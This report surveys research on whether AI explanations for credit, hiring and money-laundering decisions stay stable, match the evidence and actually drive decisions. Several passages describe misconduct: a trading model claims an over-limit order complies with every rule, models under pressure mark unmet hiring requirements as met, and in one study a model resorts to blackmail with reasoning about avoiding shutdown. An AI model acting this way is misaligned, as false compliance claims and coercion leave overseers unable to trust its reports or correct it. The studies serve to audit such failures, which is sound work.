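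Hwang and colleagues attribute much of this to near-ties, where several inputs contribute almost equally and a tiny change in their contributions can reorder them. A validator who looked only at the size of the changes would have missed the problem, because by that measure almost no pair of runs differed by more than a benchmark for randomly generated explanations.

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations for several models were less stable when the prediction was confident than when it was uncertain. A reviewer who tests only borderline cases could therefore miss unstable explanations.

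Choosing the background sample more carefully reduced disagreement about the top reason from 42.9% to 32.0%. Replacing the sampled cases with averages of clusters of similar cases made the results much more consistent between runs, but the reasons often differed from those SHAP produced with the full training data. For a decision tree, the top three reasons differed from the full-data version by more than the researchers' benchmark in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for ordinary random sampling. A bank that adopted the clustered version would pass a stability test more easily, even though it might give worse reasons.

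These results apply most directly to a bank that explains a numerical risk score with sampled SHAP. Explanations of neural networks often varied more than those of the other models, so a bank with a simpler model could expect fewer changes. Checking for these changes is also slow. Explaining the scores of 9,000 borrowers once took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, so five runs would take about five days.

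### Typos and other edits

The classifier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which compares two kinds of language model, is closer to what the auditors complained about. Encoders, such as BERT, take in a whole text and return a label. Decoders, such as Llama, predict the next token, as chatbots do, and the researchers had them predict a label. The four decoders were also much larger than the two encoders, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) compared with 110 to 125 million.

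The researchers removed one word at a time from a text and measured how far the model's confidence fell. They took the word whose removal lowered it most as the reason for the label. They then edited the text, repeated the procedure and checked whether the top word had changed. They did this 64,800 times on film reviews and news stories.

The top word changed in 47% of cases for the encoders and 12.5% for the decoders. The largest decoder, Llama 70B, had the lowest rate, at 8.3%. Few of these changes came from changed labels. When the label stayed the same, the top word still changed in about 47% of cases for the encoders, and the decoders' rates ranged from 7.5% to 13.3%. In 180 cases with BERT, LIME's top word changed 74% of the time, compared with 59% for word removal.

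The kind of edit mattered enormously.

| Edit | Top word changed, encoders | Top word changed, decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 83% | 20% |
| Shuffling nearby words | 69% | 22% |
| Using synonyms, or translating into German and back | About 3% | About 2% |

Edits that kept the meaning hardly ever changed the reason, even for encoders. Deleting words can change a text's meaning and sometimes removes the top word itself. Judging from the overall average, swapping or deleting letters changed the encoders' top word in roughly 60% of cases, but even the mildest setting altered 5% of the characters, which would be 100 errors in a 2,000-character résumé. The experiment therefore doesn't reproduce the auditors' case, in which correcting one typo changed the reason.

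The encoder results are also open to some doubt. RoBERTa, one of the two encoders, gave the same label in 100% of cases, to three decimal places, even though some edits removed a fifth of the words. A classifier that gave every text the same label would do this too, and the paper contains no accuracy scores to rule it out. The decoders may have had a different advantage. If removing any single word leaves a very confident model's confidence unchanged, all the words tie, and the researchers break ties by a fixed rule such as taking the leftmost word, which would look like perfect stability.

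Zhang and colleagues recommend the largest decoders for audit and compliance work, although explanations from Llama 70B cost 636 times as much as those from BERT. Explanations from the smaller decoders, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, cost 64 times as much as BERT's. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of design from that of size, because the decoders were so much larger than BERT.

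An employer should be careful about applying this advice to written rationales, because the reasons in the experiment are single words that a separate procedure picked. A model could do well on this test and still write a different sentence about Dana on every run.

### Reasons that a language model writes

Workday's other study, *RobustExplain*, does test written explanations, but of shopping recommendations. The researchers invented 200 products and 100 shoppers with purchase histories. For 20 of the shoppers, they asked four language models to explain why a shop had recommended a product. They then altered the purchase history and asked the models to explain the same recommendation again.

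They altered it in five ways, each at five levels of severity:

- adding random items, as if from accidental clicks
- shuffling the order of events
- adding items from categories the shopper seldom used, as if someone else shared the account
- replacing some items with others from different categories, as if the shopper's tastes had changed
- removing details such as ratings and dates.

The similarity between explanations before and after the changes averaged 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score combines four measures, which averaged 0.71 for length, 0.60 for overall word use, 0.48 for keywords and 0.38 for phrasing. The largest model scored about 8% higher than the smallest ones (0.532 against 0.492). The average fell only 1.7% from the mildest changes (0.533) to the most severe (0.524).

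Workday's *Are AI Explanations Dependable?*, the company's article about the study, concludes that the models reacted to the presence of a change rather than its size. A simpler possibility is that the explanations would have varied about as much if nothing had changed. The researchers didn't rerun the models on unaltered histories, so the study can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

Unchanged prompts can produce scores this low. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* reports a test in which a model answered the same questions about a paper eight times. The average similarity of its answers was 0.75 when a question asked for a description and 0.55 when it asked for a justification. The task and scoring differed from Workday's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model's reasons vary more than its facts when it answers the same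 question again.

Workday also reports that the models mostly preserved the overall meaning, but the score behind this claim counts shared words, so it is weak evidence of whether the meaning changed. In one example, a model first based a skincare recommendation on the shopper's skincare purchases and interest in beauty products. After the researchers added sports items, it cited her interest in beauty and personal care "alongside your active lifestyle preferences". A reviewer using reason codes would probably record the same principal reason both times and add a dubious one the second time.

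Some of the changes to the input should also have changed the explanation. At the highest severity, the researchers replaced up to half of a shopper's history with items from other categories. The 0.51 therefore combines justified changes in the explanation, unjustified changes and rewording.

Workday, which sells HR software, sponsored the research, and its article acknowledges that the researchers did not test the workplace examples it gives. The study gives Dana's employer a reason to run its own test but does not estimate what that test would find.

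### After retraining or an upgrade

Banks retrain their models as customers' behaviour changes, and an examiner may ask whether the old reasons still hold. Ozechi (2026) studied this in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, using a public dataset of online transactions, some of them fraudulent. He trained one model on the earliest 60% of the transactions and newer models on data that included later ones. To test an old explanation, he replaced its five most important inputs with typical values and measured how much the newer model's score changed.

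Replacing the inputs from the older model's explanation moved the newer model's score 72% to 77% as far as replacing the five inputs from the newer model's own explanation. Replacing five random inputs had far less effect. The old reasons were therefore still useful but out of date, and the gap did not grow over four successive periods. The models' ability to detect fraud also fell during this time, so the reasons were not the only thing that changed. An outdated explanation may also still describe the older model's decision accurately, and a reviewer of an old file needs an account of that decision.

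In a pilot study of credit scoring, researchers retrained a model on artificially altered data and compared its SHAP explanations with the original model's for the same unseen applicants. The most important inputs changed, although accuracy barely did. This is weaker evidence than Hwang and colleagues' reruns because two equally accurate models can still reach different decisions about the same applicant, so different decisions may explain some of the changes in the reasons given.

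Other results are more reassuring, at least for some models:

- *CredWise* (2026) compared a credit-risk model's SHAP rankings for 2017 and 2018. The rank correlation was 0.996 and the top five inputs were the same.
- *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) ranked the inputs of fraud models on 30 samples of transactions. Kendall's W was 0.99 for a model built from decision trees, but only about 0.50 for two neural networks.
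- *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) retrained models with 20 different random seeds. The top five inputs had an average overlap of 0.80 and 0.76 for two tree-based models, and 0.38 for a neural network.

Tree-based models look steadier than neural networks in both studies that compared them. But all three studies rank inputs by their average importance over many cases, which can hide changes for individuals. If a bank's new model switches half of its flagged customers from "near-limit deposits" to "change of address" and the other half the opposite way, the average ranking may not change, even though every flagged customer has a new reason.

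No published test appears to have compared the reasons a language model gives for the same résumés or alerts before and after an upgrade. *AutoScreen-FW* compared the judgments of separate models, not the reasons given by successive versions of one model.

### Repeat runs on résumés

The best recent evidence on hiring comes from *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), in which Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues used two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, to score 572 real CVs. They scored each CV seven times against a job description in the same occupation, changing nothing between runs.

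Luna's verdict of "fit" or "not fit" differed from its usual verdict on the same CV in 5.6% of runs, and Sol's did in 1.7%. Shortlists were much less stable. On average, a run with Luna left out 29.6% of the CVs that belonged in a top five, and a run with Sol left out 18.3%, partly because of ties at the cutoff. An employer can't fix this by lowering the temperature, because OpenAI's interface doesn't allow it while the models' reasoning is switched on.

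The researchers measured scores, not rationales, but their scoring method implies that the grounds for the scores changed too. The models rated each CV on seven criteria, including required skills, relevant experience and seniority, and a fixed formula turned the ratings into a score out of 100. If a score changed, the model must have changed at least one rating or which criteria it treated as applicable.

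Required skills, for example, has five levels and counts for 30 points, so one level is worth 7.5 points when every criterion applies. A CV might be rated "most required skills" on one run and "about half" on the next, with the verdict still "not fit". A rationale written from those ratings would change too. The same data could show how often a CV's weakest criterion changed between runs, which would be a close measure of how often the principal reason changed, but Ul Haq and colleagues report only scores, ranks and verdicts.

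The tests also included two decision models, which choose among fixed answers without writing any text. One changed its verdict in 0.7% of runs and the other never did. Some of the instability therefore seems to come from using a text-writing model for a task that doesn't need one.

The layout of a résumé can also affect how a model ranks it. When Chen and Xiao rewrote résumés without changing the facts, the order of two candidates changed in 29% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the model. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. In a fifth of the pairs, the candidates were equally qualified by design, so a tiny change in score could change their order. These figures probably overstate how often a clearly better applicant would be ranked below a weaker one.

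The résumé test by Roy and colleagues checked justifications only for inconsistencies, not for switches between true reasons. It found eight new problems in cases where the decision stayed the same, all from two of the four models.

In the same study, Roy and colleagues found no consistent effect of surnames on scores, but averages can hide differences in individual cases. After they removed two required qualifications from an IT résumé, one model gave it 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Both versions had scored 85 with the qualifications included. A single run of each version can't show whether the gap was due to the name or to random variation.

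*Thought Branches* samples a model's reasoning repeatedly, which comes closest to the method a reviewer would want. But it uses Qwen3-8B, chosen because its answers varied a lot, so the results don't show how much a typical screening tool's answers would vary.

### Money-laundering alerts

No published experiment appears to have rerun a money-laundering alert and counted how often the stated reason changes. Torres and colleagues tested the effect of removing evidence, not of rerunning an alert. Pawar and colleagues, at BNY, asked models for their reasons twice, but not about alerts, so a bank can't assume the same rate of change for its own system.

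The causes of instability should carry over to money-laundering alerts better than the percentages. If the bank scores alerts with a neural network and explains them with sampled SHAP, near-ties will probably produce different principal reasons from one run to the next, as they did for borrowers. In the earlier example, the grocer's near-limit deposits contributed 32 points and his cash share 22. With a gap that wide, the order would probably hold in most reruns, but with a gap of one point it might not. The size of the gap in his file is a better guide to the stability of his principal reason than any published average.

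A language model's written reason has no such numbers, so the bank would have to measure its stability directly. Running the model 20 times on each of 200 past alerts would produce 4,000 rationales, and someone would have to check their reason codes.

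## How to check a rationale against the evidence and the decision

If the bank runs the grocer's alert 20 times and gets structuring as the reason every time, it learns that the reason is stable but not whether it is sound. A reviewer can also check whether the file supports each statement in the rationale, whether the rationale agrees with the decision, and whether changing the fact cited in the rationale changes the decision. Anyone with the stored file can do the first two checks. The third requires the live model, so examiners and courts usually depend on tests that the bank or employer has run.

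### Is each statement in the record?

The reviewer first splits the rationale into separate claims. In "Repeated cash deposits just below $10,000 suggest an attempt to avoid reporting," the account records can confirm three claims: the grocer made several deposits, they were in cash, and each was a little under $10,000. The rest of the sentence is an inference about his purpose. Nothing in the file will confirm or refute it, so the reviewer has to judge whether it follows from the facts.

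All three factual claims in the rationale are true, but it omits the clerk's note about the shop's insurance. Checking each claim against the file reveals false claims but not omissions. To find omissions, the reviewer has to read the file first and then look for what the rationale left out.

Dana's rationale is harder to check because it is a claim that something is missing. A reviewer has to read her whole résumé to confirm "limited evidence of automated testing", and then decide whether one line counts as limited. Models can get even simpler claims of this kind wrong. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) gave small open models quiz questions with several possible answers, each with a short profile. The models had to pick an answer, name one they had ruled out, and state what its profile lacked. In about 32% of the rejections that named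 a specific fact, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

Software can do some of this checking. Exact figures, such as amounts and dates, need only a simple comparison. For ordinary sentences, several methods use a second model to check whether the cited text supports the statement, according to *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), but that model can also make mistakes.

A rationale written from numerical scores is easier to check, because the record is then a short list of numbers. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a system that scores loan applications, combines SHAP and LIME to find the inputs that mattered most, and passes the top four to a small language model to put into words. They then defined three automatic checks on the resulting text:

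- **Membership:** every input that the text names was among those passed to the model.
- **Direction:** if the text claims that an input raised or lowered the risk, the sign of its score agrees.
- **Coverage:** the text names the input with the largest score.

In one case, a 34-year-old renter who earned $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The system estimated a 94% chance of default. The size of the loan had the largest score, nearly three times the next one, but the rationale didn't mention it. It attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and reason for borrowing, although all three had scores that lowered the estimated risk. Age wasn't among the four inputs passed to the model. The rationale failed every check, even though it was fluent and correctly described the applicant as high-risk.

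This is one documented failure, and Pratama and Tseng say explicitly that it isn't a failure rate. The language model had only 2.7 billion parameters, so a larger one might well do better. But this one got directions wrong even though the prompt stated in words whether each of the four inputs increased or decreased the risk. The model ran at temperature zero, so another run would probably have produced the same wrong rationale, which would then have passed a stability test.

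The three checks are only as reliable as the importance scores they use. Across the dataset, SHAP and LIME had eight of their top ten inputs in common, but LIME's top input ranked eleventh in SHAP. A rationale could therefore pass the coverage check by naming an input that one of the two methods ranks as minor.

### Does the reason agree with the decision?

A rationale can be accurate in every detail and still support the opposite decision. A recent test on sanctions alerts has some clear examples. Banks must check their customers against official sanctions lists, and searching by name produces many false matches. An analyst clears an alert if the customer is plainly someone else and escalates it otherwise.

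Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, created 12,200 synthetic customers, some modelled on people on UK and EU sanctions lists, and had three open models handle the resulting 7,383 alerts. A written policy allowed a model to clear an alert only if the customer's date of birth conflicted with every date on the list entry, or if the name was a different name. Spelling variants and small date discrepancies, such as a swapped day and month, were not grounds for clearing an alert. Each model had to classify the date as a match, a minor discrepancy or a conflict, classify the name similarly, and then give a decision and a reason.

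Because these classifications come from fixed lists, a program can check them. The models described the date correctly in 98.3% to 98.5% of alerts, and their decisions followed their own classifications in 98.6% to 100%. Even 98.6% leaves about 100 contradictions among 7,383 alerts, some of them serious. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, cleared 24 people who were on the lists, and in 17 of those cases its own classifications called for escalation. A reviewer who read only the stated reason would have found a sound analysis and might have missed that the decision contradicted it.

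Huyut points out that comparing the classifications with the decision takes no effort. But this check would have missed all 38 listed people whom the other two models wrongly cleared, because the models' classifications were consistent with their decisions. In 24 of those cases, the models reported a date conflict that didn't exist, and in the other 14 they treated a variant of the listed name as a different name. A program that compares dates would have caught the first 24 errors, but someone who knows how names vary would have had to review the other 14.

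The test's headline result depended on an error in its data. Huyut had registered the analysis in advance, including a safety standard that required a model to show that it missed at most 2 percentage points more listed people than a simple rule did. All three models met it. Huyut then discovered that an error in the program that generated the synthetic customers had given 21 of them dates of birth that conflicted with the list. The rule had correctly cleared these customers, but the analysis had counted them as misses. Without them, the rule missed nobody, the models missed 1.6% to 2.2%, and none met the standard. The error doesn't affect the figures for date descriptions, and the counts of wrongly cleared people exclude these customers.

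Improper pressure can also create a mismatch between a decision and the reason given for it. In the hiring audit by Roy and colleagues, the pressure came from people without the necessary authority or from text inside the résumé. The justification had new problems in all 93 cases where the pressure reversed the decision, but in only 8 of the 2,098 where it didn't.

The 93 out of 93 result is less surprising than it looks, because the résumés and screening rules hadn't changed, so there were few honest ways to justify a reversed decision. In one example, a model shortlisted a candidate by marking an unmet requirement as met, which a reviewer would see by checking the résumé. In another, a model changed its decision to a rejection but gave reasons for shortlisting the candidate, which anyone could notice by reading the reasons next to the decision. The eight other cases may be harder to find,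 because a reviewer who looks only for altered decisions would have no reason to open those files.

A rationale can also agree with the decision and still be false. Suppose a manager with the authority to make exceptions waives the testing requirement for Dana. The employer can then shortlist her, but the file should record that her testing experience is limited and that the manager waived the requirement. A rationale claiming that she meets the requirement would agree with the decision to shortlist her, but it would be untrue. Roy and colleagues recommend keeping evidence, exceptions and decisions separate in the record so that a reviewer can tell what the outcome depended on.

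### Does the decision change when the cited fact does?

The bank could test the grocer's rationale by replacing his five deposits with five of about $4,000, leaving the rest of the file unchanged and running the alert again. If the model then recommends dismissal, the size of the deposits mattered. If it still recommends escalation but cites the change of address, the original reason probably wasn't necessary for the decision. It may still have been sufficient, like Sam's employment gap, which would have ruled him out with or without the certificate.

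The tester needs a baseline of unedited runs, as in a stability test. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a good procedure. The researchers took a model that forecasts events from news articles, removed one article at a time and averaged three runs of each version. They compared the change in the forecast with the ordinary variation between runs of the same prompt. They also looked for articles whose removal moved the forecast by more than five percentage points but left the written reasoning unchanged. A bank could use the same method to look for hidden influences on the grocer's alert, such as his shop's postcode.

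The rationale in Dana's case cites missing evidence, so the tester has to add that evidence rather than remove anything. Rastogi did this with the quiz questions. In one, a model ruled out a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence stating that the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that film. Adding, in the same place, a sentence of similar length about a season of Chilean football had no effect.

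On 25 questions across the first three models, only the missing fact led the model to choose the edited answer, while on 7 only the irrelevant sentence did. This suggests the stated reason often had some connection to the choice. For three other models the counts were 10 and 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Rastogi's strongest result concerned irrelevant sentences rather than the missing facts. When questions had six possible answers, an irrelevant sentence drew the model toward an answer more often if it was in the profile of the answer the model had named (36 cases) than if it was in the profile of one the model had never mentioned (9 cases). So if a tester adds a line about test automation to Dana's résumé and her score goes up, it may have risen simply because a line was added, whatever the line said. The tester should also try an irrelevant line of the same length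 in the same place.

The software that counts the results also needs checking. Rastogi's program at first recorded the wrong choice in 17% of the responses that could be checked, using the answer the model had just rejected. With that mistake, the study would have reported six statistically significant comparisons instead of four. Checking a sample of the responses by hand is tedious but could have exposed the mistake.

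*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) explains that a model might answer from what it learned in training and then add a citation that is plausible, or even correct, but had no influence on the answer. To test for this, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had models answer questions from five numbered passages and cite one passage for each sentence. They then copied four words from the model's answer into a passage it hadn't cited and asked the question again.

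In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. After researchers added four words to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still available. An ordinary model with 7 billion parameters moved its citation in this way for 9% to 15% of its claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for only 3% on questions about other web pages. The edited passage contained some of the right words, so the citation wasn't random. But if a citation moves to wherever the words match, it is weak evidence of what the model used.

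Khan and Bhuyan also show why the test needs an unedited comparison. In one version, the researchers edited passages that the models were already citing for other sentences, so the citation rate before the edit was 100%. After the edit, it fell to between 79% and 90%, which would look terrible without that comparison.

If a model writes out its reasoning before it decides, a tester can experiment on that reasoning. *Thought Branches* did this with scenarios in which a model sometimes resorts to blackmail. The model's reasoning included sentences about protecting itself from being shut down. When the researchers resampled the reasoning, they found that those sentences had little effect on whether the model resorted to blackmail. A reviewer who had read only one transcript would probably have concluded, wrongly, that self-preservation was the main motive.

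### An alert system with the checks built in

The system by Torres and colleagues, which produced the grocer's rationale, combines most of these checks. For his alert it would work like this.

1. **Evidence identifiers.** Each item in the bank's records gets a fixed identifier, a date, a source type and a label that controls who may see it. The list of deposits might be T3 and the clerk's note K2.
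2. **Retrieval.** The software selects items by customer, period, type of alert and access rights, then ranks them by relevance. It takes some from each source, so that transactions don't crowd out the customer's file, and prefers the latest version of each policy.
3. **Structured output.** The model fills in a form with its recommendation, its confidence, a short rationale with identifiers, and suggested next steps. Supporting evidence goes in one field and contradicting or missing evidence in another, which gives the insurance note an obvious place.
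4. **Verification and repair.** A program confirms that every cited identifier exists and that amounts and dates match the records. If the model adds up the deposits to $49,400 instead of $47,400, the program sends back that specific error and the model tries again.
5. **Counterfactual check.** The model proposes small, plausible changes to the facts it relied on, such as deposits that are no longer near the limit. A separate validator, which can be a set of rules or a simple scoring model, tests whether the change affects the risk. The language model then runs again on the altered file, and its new rationale has to fit the new facts. The system also removes important evidence to see whether the model stops citing it.

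Step 3 helps reveal omissions because an empty field for contradicting evidence is easy to notice. A weakness of Step 5 is that a change counts only if it alters the validator's score or decision, so the check partly measures whether the stated reason affects a different model's output.

Torres and colleagues compared the full system with a language model alone and with a version that had retrieval but no counterfactual checks.

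| Measure | Language model alone | With retrieval | With retrieval and counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation validity (cited identifiers that exist) | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Evidence support (sentences whose cited evidence contains the facts mentioned) | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Faithfulness when key evidence is removed | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Inconsistent amounts, dates or limits | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
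| Invented policies | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| F1 for escalation (combines precision and recall) | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Retrieval brought most of the improvement in grounding and accuracy. The counterfactual checks mainly improved faithfulness, which rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while F1 rose by only 0.03. A bank that judged the checks on accuracy alone would see little reason to add them.

Several details weaken the results in the table. The language model on its own was given only a summary of the alert and some transactions, so its grounding scores were poor partly because it had much less to cite. The program in step 4 rejects invented identifiers, which should bring citation validity to 1.00, and the paper doesn't explain why it falls 2% short. The full system also tests itself by removing evidence before the researchers score it by removing evidence, which probably inflates its score.

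The measure of evidence support is also fairly crude because it looks for matching names and figures. A sentence that correctly lists the grocer's five deposits and then concludes that he must be a drug dealer could count as supported. Torres and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger test would require experts to review the rationales.

The main synthetic dataset imitates records from one bank, Spar Nord. The researchers wrote the policy documents and generated the case notes themselves, and they don't name the language models they used. Real files are messier. For example, a clerk's note about insurance might be vague, out of date or in the wrong folder.

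The researchers also define a stability measure, which counts how often the decision stays the same after irrelevant changes, such as reordering equivalent transactions. The measure doesn't cover the rationale, so the bank can't use it to check whether the grocer's reason would stay the same. The paper also reports no results for it. A bank that adopted the whole design would still have to rerun alerts and compare reason codes.

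These extra runs cost money, so Torres and colleagues suggest using the full system only on the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts. That is sensible, but it would leave many dismissals unchecked. Huyut recommends that human reviewers check a sample of the alerts a model clears rather than the ones it escalates, because a wrongly cleared alert can let a listed person through.

### What passing all three checks leaves unknown

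Suppose the grocer's rationale passes every check: the file supports each statement, the reason agrees with the recommendation, and the model recommends dismissal when the tester changes the deposits to $4,000. The bank has learned that the size of the deposits affects the recommendation, but not why. The model may have inferred that the grocer was avoiding the reporting limit. But it would also pass if it reacted to any run of cash deposits above $9,000, regardless of the limit, and took the phrase about avoiding reporting from the bank's policy.

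Further edits could distinguish these two explanations. If the tester changed the reporting limit in the file to $30,000, a model that was reasoning about evasion should stop treating the deposits as suspicious, but a model that was reacting to their size should not. But the tester can only rule out explanations that someone has thought of. Every rerun is also a new decision on a slightly different file, which is one reason Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reasons in that study caused the original choices.

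*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) treats an explanation as a claim about behaviour that edits can test, not as a description of the model's internal computation. In one example, a model misdescribed what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 responses. After a change to two names in the code, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. This is strong evidence that the names misled the model, but it doesn't show how they did so.

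Looking inside the model doesn't yet help much with this kind of question. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They asked another AI system to predict whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier experiments, where researchers trained a model to hide something and others had to find it.

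A reason can also be faithful but incomplete. In the credit system built by Pratama and Tseng, an applicant's previous defaults ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs, so a rationale that follows the scores would almost never mention them. But the lender also assigns each loan a grade, which reflects previous defaults, and the grade ranked second. An applicant who reads that the grade counted against her learns the model's reason but not what the grade was based on.

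It is harder still to tell whether a reason is right about the crime, because a bank rarely knows which transactions really belong to a laundering scheme. Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, could check this because they used synthetic data in which the schemes were known. For 35 flagged transactions, they compared the related transactions that an explanation tool picked out with the real members of the scheme. The average overlap was 21.4%, compared with 10.5% for a simpler method and 1.0% for random choice. They call this a test of faithfulness, but a low overlap could mean either that the tool misreported what the model relied on or that the model detected the laundering by some other sign.

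Dana mostly wants to know whether more evidence of testing would have got her through, so the model's internal process may matter less to her than it seems. The employer can answer her question by adding that evidence to her résumé and running it again several times. In its ruling on the Austrian credit check, the EU's highest court suggested that this kind of information might be enough. But if her graduation date also lowered her score, she will find out only if someone also changes the date.

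## How human and automated reviewers judge rationales

A reviewer can check the rationale for the grocer's account against the file and the decision, but must still accept or reject it. Approving a fluent rationale that misstates the account records is a false acceptance, and rejecting a clumsy one that states them correctly is a false rejection. The reviewer may be a second language model, since a bank that generates thousands of rationales can't easily have people read them all.

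### Approving an order because of its explanation

The clearest experiment on this concerns trading compliance rather than money-laundering review. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a stock market in which language models place orders under rules such as a daily limit on price movements. With each order, the model gives its reasoning and a statement about compliance, and a program accepts or rejects the order under fixed rules. In one case, a model noted that a stock had risen 15.4%, well past the 10% limit, but still tried to sell at that price and claimed that the order complied with every constraint.

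The researchers took 256 such orders, half of which the program had rejected, and asked four models whether each should go through. The table shows the percentage of rejected orders that each model wrongly approved.

| Monitor | Rules, portfolio and order | Trader's rationale added | Rationale and checking instructions | Rationale and the program's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 6.25 | 14.84 | 1.56 | 0.0 |
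| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9 | 14.8 | 12.9 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 18.3 | 15.7 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 20.3 | 17.6 | 17.0 | 0.9 |

For Claude Fable, the rationale raised the number of false acceptances from 8 to 19 out of 128, and the checking instructions cut it to 2. Neither had a clear effect on the other three monitors. Claude Fable also approved all the valid orders, so the instructions didn't work by making it reject more of everything.

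Every version of the prompt told the monitors to treat the rationale only as a claim to check. The instructions that helped Claude Fable also listed what to compare with the order, including available cash, holdings, same-day purchases and price limits. A bank that only tells its monitor to be sceptical may therefore see little benefit.

The last column shows only whether a monitor uses an answer it has been given. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved about one in seven of the orders that the program had rejected, even when told of the decision.

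These rates don't apply to the grocer's case. A program can check whether an order exceeds the trader's cash, but the right answer to the grocer's alert depends on why he deposited the money, which no program can determine.

### Leniency and discrimination

In a larger experiment, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models assess answers to questions about images such as charts and medical scans, using the same answers with and without an explanation. Adding a plain explanation reduced the share of wrong answers the judges rejected from 42.4% to 29.7%, and the share of right answers they rejected from 23.3% to 12.6%.

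The explanations therefore rescued right answers nearly as often as they got wrong ones through. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong (d′) from its reluctance to accept anything (c):

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

W is the share of wrong answers rejected and R is the share of right answers rejected. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. For the averages above, d′ barely changes, from 0.54 to 0.61, while c falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges became considerably more lenient without becoming much better at the task. Cai and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they calculated d′ and c for each judge separately.

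A bank that tracked only its judge's overall accuracy would probably not notice that the judge was accepting more wrong answers, because accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The judges also accepted more right answers, which made up for most of the additional wrong ones.

Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, had about the same average effect on judges as a plain explanation. Generic text with no details made judges slightly more likely to reject answers, so the specific support for an answer seems to matter more than the presence of an explanation. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had an explanation.

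*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that arguments written by models changed how plausible both people and models rated answers to common-sense questions. The study collected 3,000 ratings from people and 13,600 from models. An investigator reading about an unfamiliar business might be easier to sway, since they would know less about it than most people know about everyday life, but the study didn't test that.

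Readers can also be too suspicious. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers tried to tell from text alone whether AI systems had followed instructions about how to carry out a task. By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 compliant responses. The task was deliberately hard, but it illustrates the position of an examiner who has only the stored text.

### When the judge varies too

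A judge can also give different reasons for its own verdicts. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026), a third study from Workday, tested language models as judges of text from two HR software tools, neither of which screens job applicants. One drafts performance reviews and the other writes "career vision statements" for employees. The judges had to decide whether each text followed the software's instructions.

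Shergadwala turned the instructions into yes-or-no questions, which experts reviewed, and divided them into two types. Objective questions, such as whether a review has at most 200 words, have answers anyone can verify, while subjective questions, such as whether the tone is constructive, require interpretation. Shergadwala excluded instructions that apply only under some condition, because a judge who finds no sign of one in the text can't tell whether the software broke the rule or the rule didn't apply.

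The judges were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, all well behind today's leading models. Each judged 320 texts 90 times at temperature zero. Average agreement on the verdict was at least 99.3% for both types of question in both applications. Shergadwala measured the stability of the reasons by using software to group matching justifications and taking the share of runs in the largest group.

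| Question for the judge | Type | Runs giving the most common reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the review have at most 200 words? | Objective | 19% |
| Does it include at least two project examples? | Objective | 96% |
| Is the vision statement action-oriented? | Subjective | 35% |
| Does the review avoid corporate jargon? | Subjective | 76% |
| Is the headline a punchy slogan? | Subjective | 83% |

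The low scores can have different causes. A judge might pass a review on one run because it has 185 words and on another because it has 192. Both counts are under the limit, so the verdict is the same, but at least one count is wrong. When deciding whether a statement is action-oriented, the judge might cite "transform" on one run and "lead" on the next, and both words could be in the text. The grouping software also treated 155 and 156 as different reasons, so it probably counted some rewordings as new reasons too.

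Near-perfect agreement on verdicts can be as uninformative as a rationale that never changes. Shergadwala raises the possibility that the judges were defaulting to "yes" and making up justifications for it. The study recommends using ordinary code for anything a program can verify and a language model only for questions of meaning.

If both the rationale and the judge's verdict vary between runs, one approval is weak evidence that a rerun would also be approved. Suppose the bank's model cites structuring in 11 of 20 runs and an unusual volume of cash in the other 9. The judge approves the structuring rationale 90% of the time and the cash rationale 40% of the time. The overall approval rate is 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.4, or 67.5%, so if both the model and the judge were rerun, the rationale would be rejected about one time in three.

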